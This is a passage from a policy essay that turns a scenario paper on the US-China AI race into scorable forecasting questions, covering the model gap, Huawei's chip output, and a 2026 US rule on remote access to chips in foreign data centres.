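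The evidence for scenarios and forecasting is better separately than in combination. In the fishery experiment, people who saw scenarios chose more robust policies, and in the intelligence community's tournament, training in probability improved forecasts. Nobody appears to have tested the combination by randomly assigning officials to receive scenarios, forecasts or both.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether, before 1 January 2030, a Chinese organisation would make or sell extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that could print at least 90 wafers an hour. Anthropic's argument depends on China lacking such machines. The initiative shut down before the deadline, so someone else will have to score the question.

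Still, its wording is a good model. A laboratory prototype that prints a few wafers would make headlines but would not count. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* criticizes a 2021 survey on the subject for vague wording and notes that existing forecasts change with the choice of words.

### A scored version of *2028*

The table turns the links in Anthropic's chain into questions. Its first row uses total processing performance (TPP), a unit from American export rules that measures a chip's computing power.

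| Link | Question | Deadline | Who settles it | Scorable by the end of 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in foreign data centres | Will US rules require a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies? | 31 December 2027 | US Code of Federal Regulations | Yes |
| China's own chips | What was Huawei's output of AI chips in 2027 as a share of Nvidia's, in TPP? | 30 June 2028 | Epoch AI, or another research group chosen in advance | Yes |
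| Distillation | Will a federal law ban the use of fraudulent accounts to train rival models? | 31 December 2027 | Congress's public record of laws | Yes for the law, no for its effect |
| Model gap | How many months behind American models is the best Chinese model? | 31 December 2028 | Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | Yes, for models already released |
| Adoption abroad | In how many of the 20 most populous countries outside the US and China is an American chatbot the most visited? | December 2028 | A web-traffic company chosen in advance | Partly |
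| Rules and norms | None that passes the clairvoyance test | | | No |
| Security and deterrence | None that passes the clairvoyance test | | | No |
| Safety | How many of the 13 leading Chinese labs counted in 2025 published safety evaluations in 2028? | 31 December 2028 | A repeat of the 2025 count | Partly |

The central measure is the gap between American and Chinese models, which can be scored on Epoch AI's index, a single scale that combines many tests. The gap on 31 December 2028 would be the number of months since an American model first reached the best Chinese score to date. A gap of twelve months or more would match Anthropic's good branch, and six or fewer would match its bad one. Anything in between fits neither, so an official should ask for a probability for each of the three ranges.

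The index can't settle everything Anthropic claims about the gap. In the good branch, China doesn't match a 2028 American release until 2029 or 2030, and nobody can confirm that timing before China catches up. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so if American labs hold back their best models six months longer than Chinese labs do, it will understate the gap by about six months.

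The AI Futures Project recently put the American lead over Chinese labs at about four months. If it is still four months at the end of 2026, the two ends of Anthropic's range for the end of 2028 imply very different slowdowns in China. For the lead to reach 12 months, Chinese labs would have to make 16 months of American progress in 24 months, which is two thirds of the American pace. For it to reach 24 months, they would have to make only four months of progress in that time, which is one sixth of the American pace.

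Anthropic's forecast can also be tested early. If the gap grows steadily to 12 months, it should be about eight months at the end of 2027. If it is still four months then, Chinese labs would have to advance at a third of the American pace during 2028 for the forecast to come true.

Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is easier to define but also easier to misread. If Huawei's output grew by half in 2027 while Nvidia's tripled, the share would fall from 4% to 2%, as in the analysis Anthropic cites, even though Huawei had grown quickly. Forecasters should therefore also estimate Huawei's absolute output.

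Of the links that can be measured, adoption abroad has the weakest measure. Web traffic misses companies that download Chinese models and run them on their own machines, and it counts someone who uses Moonshot's model through Perplexity as a user of American AI. Anthropic also cares about who owns the data centres, so a fuller set of questions would include how many countries have large Huawei or Alibaba AI data centres, which someone would have to count by hand.

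Claims about norms and deterrence are harder to score because the same evidence can have different causes. A count of Chinese hacking attacks would rise if defenders got better at finding them. A peaceful year might mean that America's lead had deterred Beijing, or that Beijing had no plans to attack. The safety question is only a partial substitute, because it measures what Chinese labs publish, while Anthropic's claim is also about whether American labs take more care when they are far ahead.

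### Questions that divide the camps

Interested parties can help choose questions without controlling the answers. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues* describes a process in which stakeholders say what matters in interviews and surveys, and a crowd then makes the forecasts. Anthropic, Nvidia and Jeffrey Ding could each propose questions they expect the others to get wrong.

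Forecasting the model gap wouldn't separate Anthropic's view from Ding's very well, because his main doubts are about the effects of a gap. He thinks China would be slow to adopt AI even with models as good as America's, while in Anthropic's bad scenario China adopts it faster. So a forecaster could ask whether, if the gap is six months or less at the end of 2028, a larger share of companies will use AI in China than in the US. A single survey would have to ask companies in both countries the same question. If the gap is larger, the forecast wouldn't be scored.

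Another question is whether American economic growth will exceed 8.7% in 2028. In Anthropic's good branch, AI is producing "unprecedented economic growth" that year, which read literally means growth above the post-war record of 8.7%, set in 1950. Ding, who expects AI to spread over decades, would think this unlikely. So would the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed, who gave only about a 10% chance to growth above 4.6%. Anthropic may have meant something looser, in which case a number would make the claim easier to score.

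Predictions about Nvidia are harder to score. Chinese companies' share of their home chip market is an unreliable measure, because if Washington banned all chip sales to China, Chinese firms would have nearly the whole market however bad their chips were.

Exports of Chinese AI chips are more useful, because Anthropic and Nvidia expect them to rise under opposite policies. In the bad branch of Anthropic's scenario, Huawei can sell chips abroad because American chips are meeting demand in China. Nvidia's argument implies that Huawei will export more if controls force China to build its own industry. If Chinese chips spread abroad while controls are tight, that would support Nvidia's view, whereas their spread after Washington has loosened controls would support Anthropic's. For now, Chinese firms are too short of chips at home to export many.

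### What has changed since May

The first question already has a provisional answer. On 31 May, 17 days after Anthropic published its paper, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, told exporters to keep seeking licences for companies with a Chinese parent (BIS, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that this requirement dates from 2023, so the guidance clarified the controls more than it tightened them. Data centres that had received chips without a valid licence could keep using them until further notice.

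The November rule goes much further. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. The threshold is only 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The Institute for Progress projects that Chinese firms use about a million abroad. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent and the exporter files reports.

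The rule exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media, so data centre operators will have to distinguish that work from model training. It is also less permanent than a law. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November with 60 days still left for public comment. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill on remote access and senators have proposed others.

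Washington has also loosened some chip controls. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets conditions for licences to sell some chips to China, including that shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number sold for use in the US. The policy covers the kind of chips that Beijing has been holding up in Hong Kong. American policy is now tight on chips rented abroad and looser on some chips sold directly, and Anthropic's paper has no scenario with that combination.

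The model gap shows no clear change. The AI Futures Project's four-month figure is consistent with what Anthropic wrote in May. It is too early to expect a change, because data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and models trained before then will keep appearing for months afterwards.

We can guess the size of the effect. Suppose Chinese firms lost all the computing power they get from overseas data centres, which Kok and colleagues estimate at about 30% of their total, and that their compute normally doubles every year. They would fall about six months behind their own schedule, because making up a 30% loss takes about half a year at that rate. If model quality kept pace with compute, the gap would grow from four months to ten. Six months is a large effect for one rule, but a ten-month gap is still short of Anthropic's 12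 to 24 months.

The estimate is crude. It leaves out distillation and the compounding that Anthropic describes, either of which could lengthen the gap, as well as licences, smuggling and purchases of domestic chips, which would shorten it. And if Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models abroad, losing 30% of the total could remove more than 30% of what they use to train those models. Anthropic could replace these guesses with better ones, but its paper offers none.

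### What the record can and can't say

Washington introduced the controls on foreign data centres that Anthropic asked for, but this meets only part of the condition in Anthropic's scenario. It isn't evidence that the predicted consequences will follow. Those consequences will also be hard to attribute to the rule, because if Chinese labs are short of compute in 2027, both the rule and Beijing's refusal to let in the H200s will be reasons.

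News of Chinese evasion, relations with Beijing and a dispute inside the government all influenced when the rule arrived, and at least the first two could affect the gap directly. The rule came a week after Jensen Huang resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual.

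Comparing forecasts from just before and just after the announcement might isolate the rule's effect, as share prices did on election night in 2004. If a panel's median forecast for the 2028 gap had risen from six months on 15 November to eight on 17 November, the two-month difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much the panel thought the rule would widen the gap. It might still be too low, because Morrison Foerster, another law firm, notes that people generally expected some of the changes, and forecasters would already have allowed for those.

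Even the final result in 2028 will only partly settle whether Anthropic is right about what controls do. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that Anthropic is right or wrong. She puts the chance of a gap of at least 12 months at 50% if Anthropic is right and 20% if it is wrong. A gap that long should raise her confidence that Anthropic is right from 50% to about 71%, and a shorter one should lower it to about 38%. She would still need the evidence on each link, because one country's history is only one observation.

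### Questions to put to any scenario

Officials who receive a paper like *2028* can ask its author for written answers, though they can't run a forecasting tournament before the next vote.

1. What probability do you give each branch, and how much is left for futures that match neither?
2. What would happen under the policy we already have, properly enforced?
3. What will have happened a year from now if you are right, and what result would make you change your advice?
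4. Why does the government adopt your policy in one branch and not in the other, and could that reason change the outcome without the policy?
5. Who will judge the result, and have you agreed on them with someone who thinks you are wrong?

Anthropic could answer the first of these questions today for the gap in 2028, now that part of its advice is in force. If it gave a 40% chance to an American lead of 12 months or more, readers would have a forecast to score, and Congress would know that the company considered its good scenario less likely than not. If it gave 90%, it would have to explain how Chinese labs will slow to two thirds of the American pace or less within two years.
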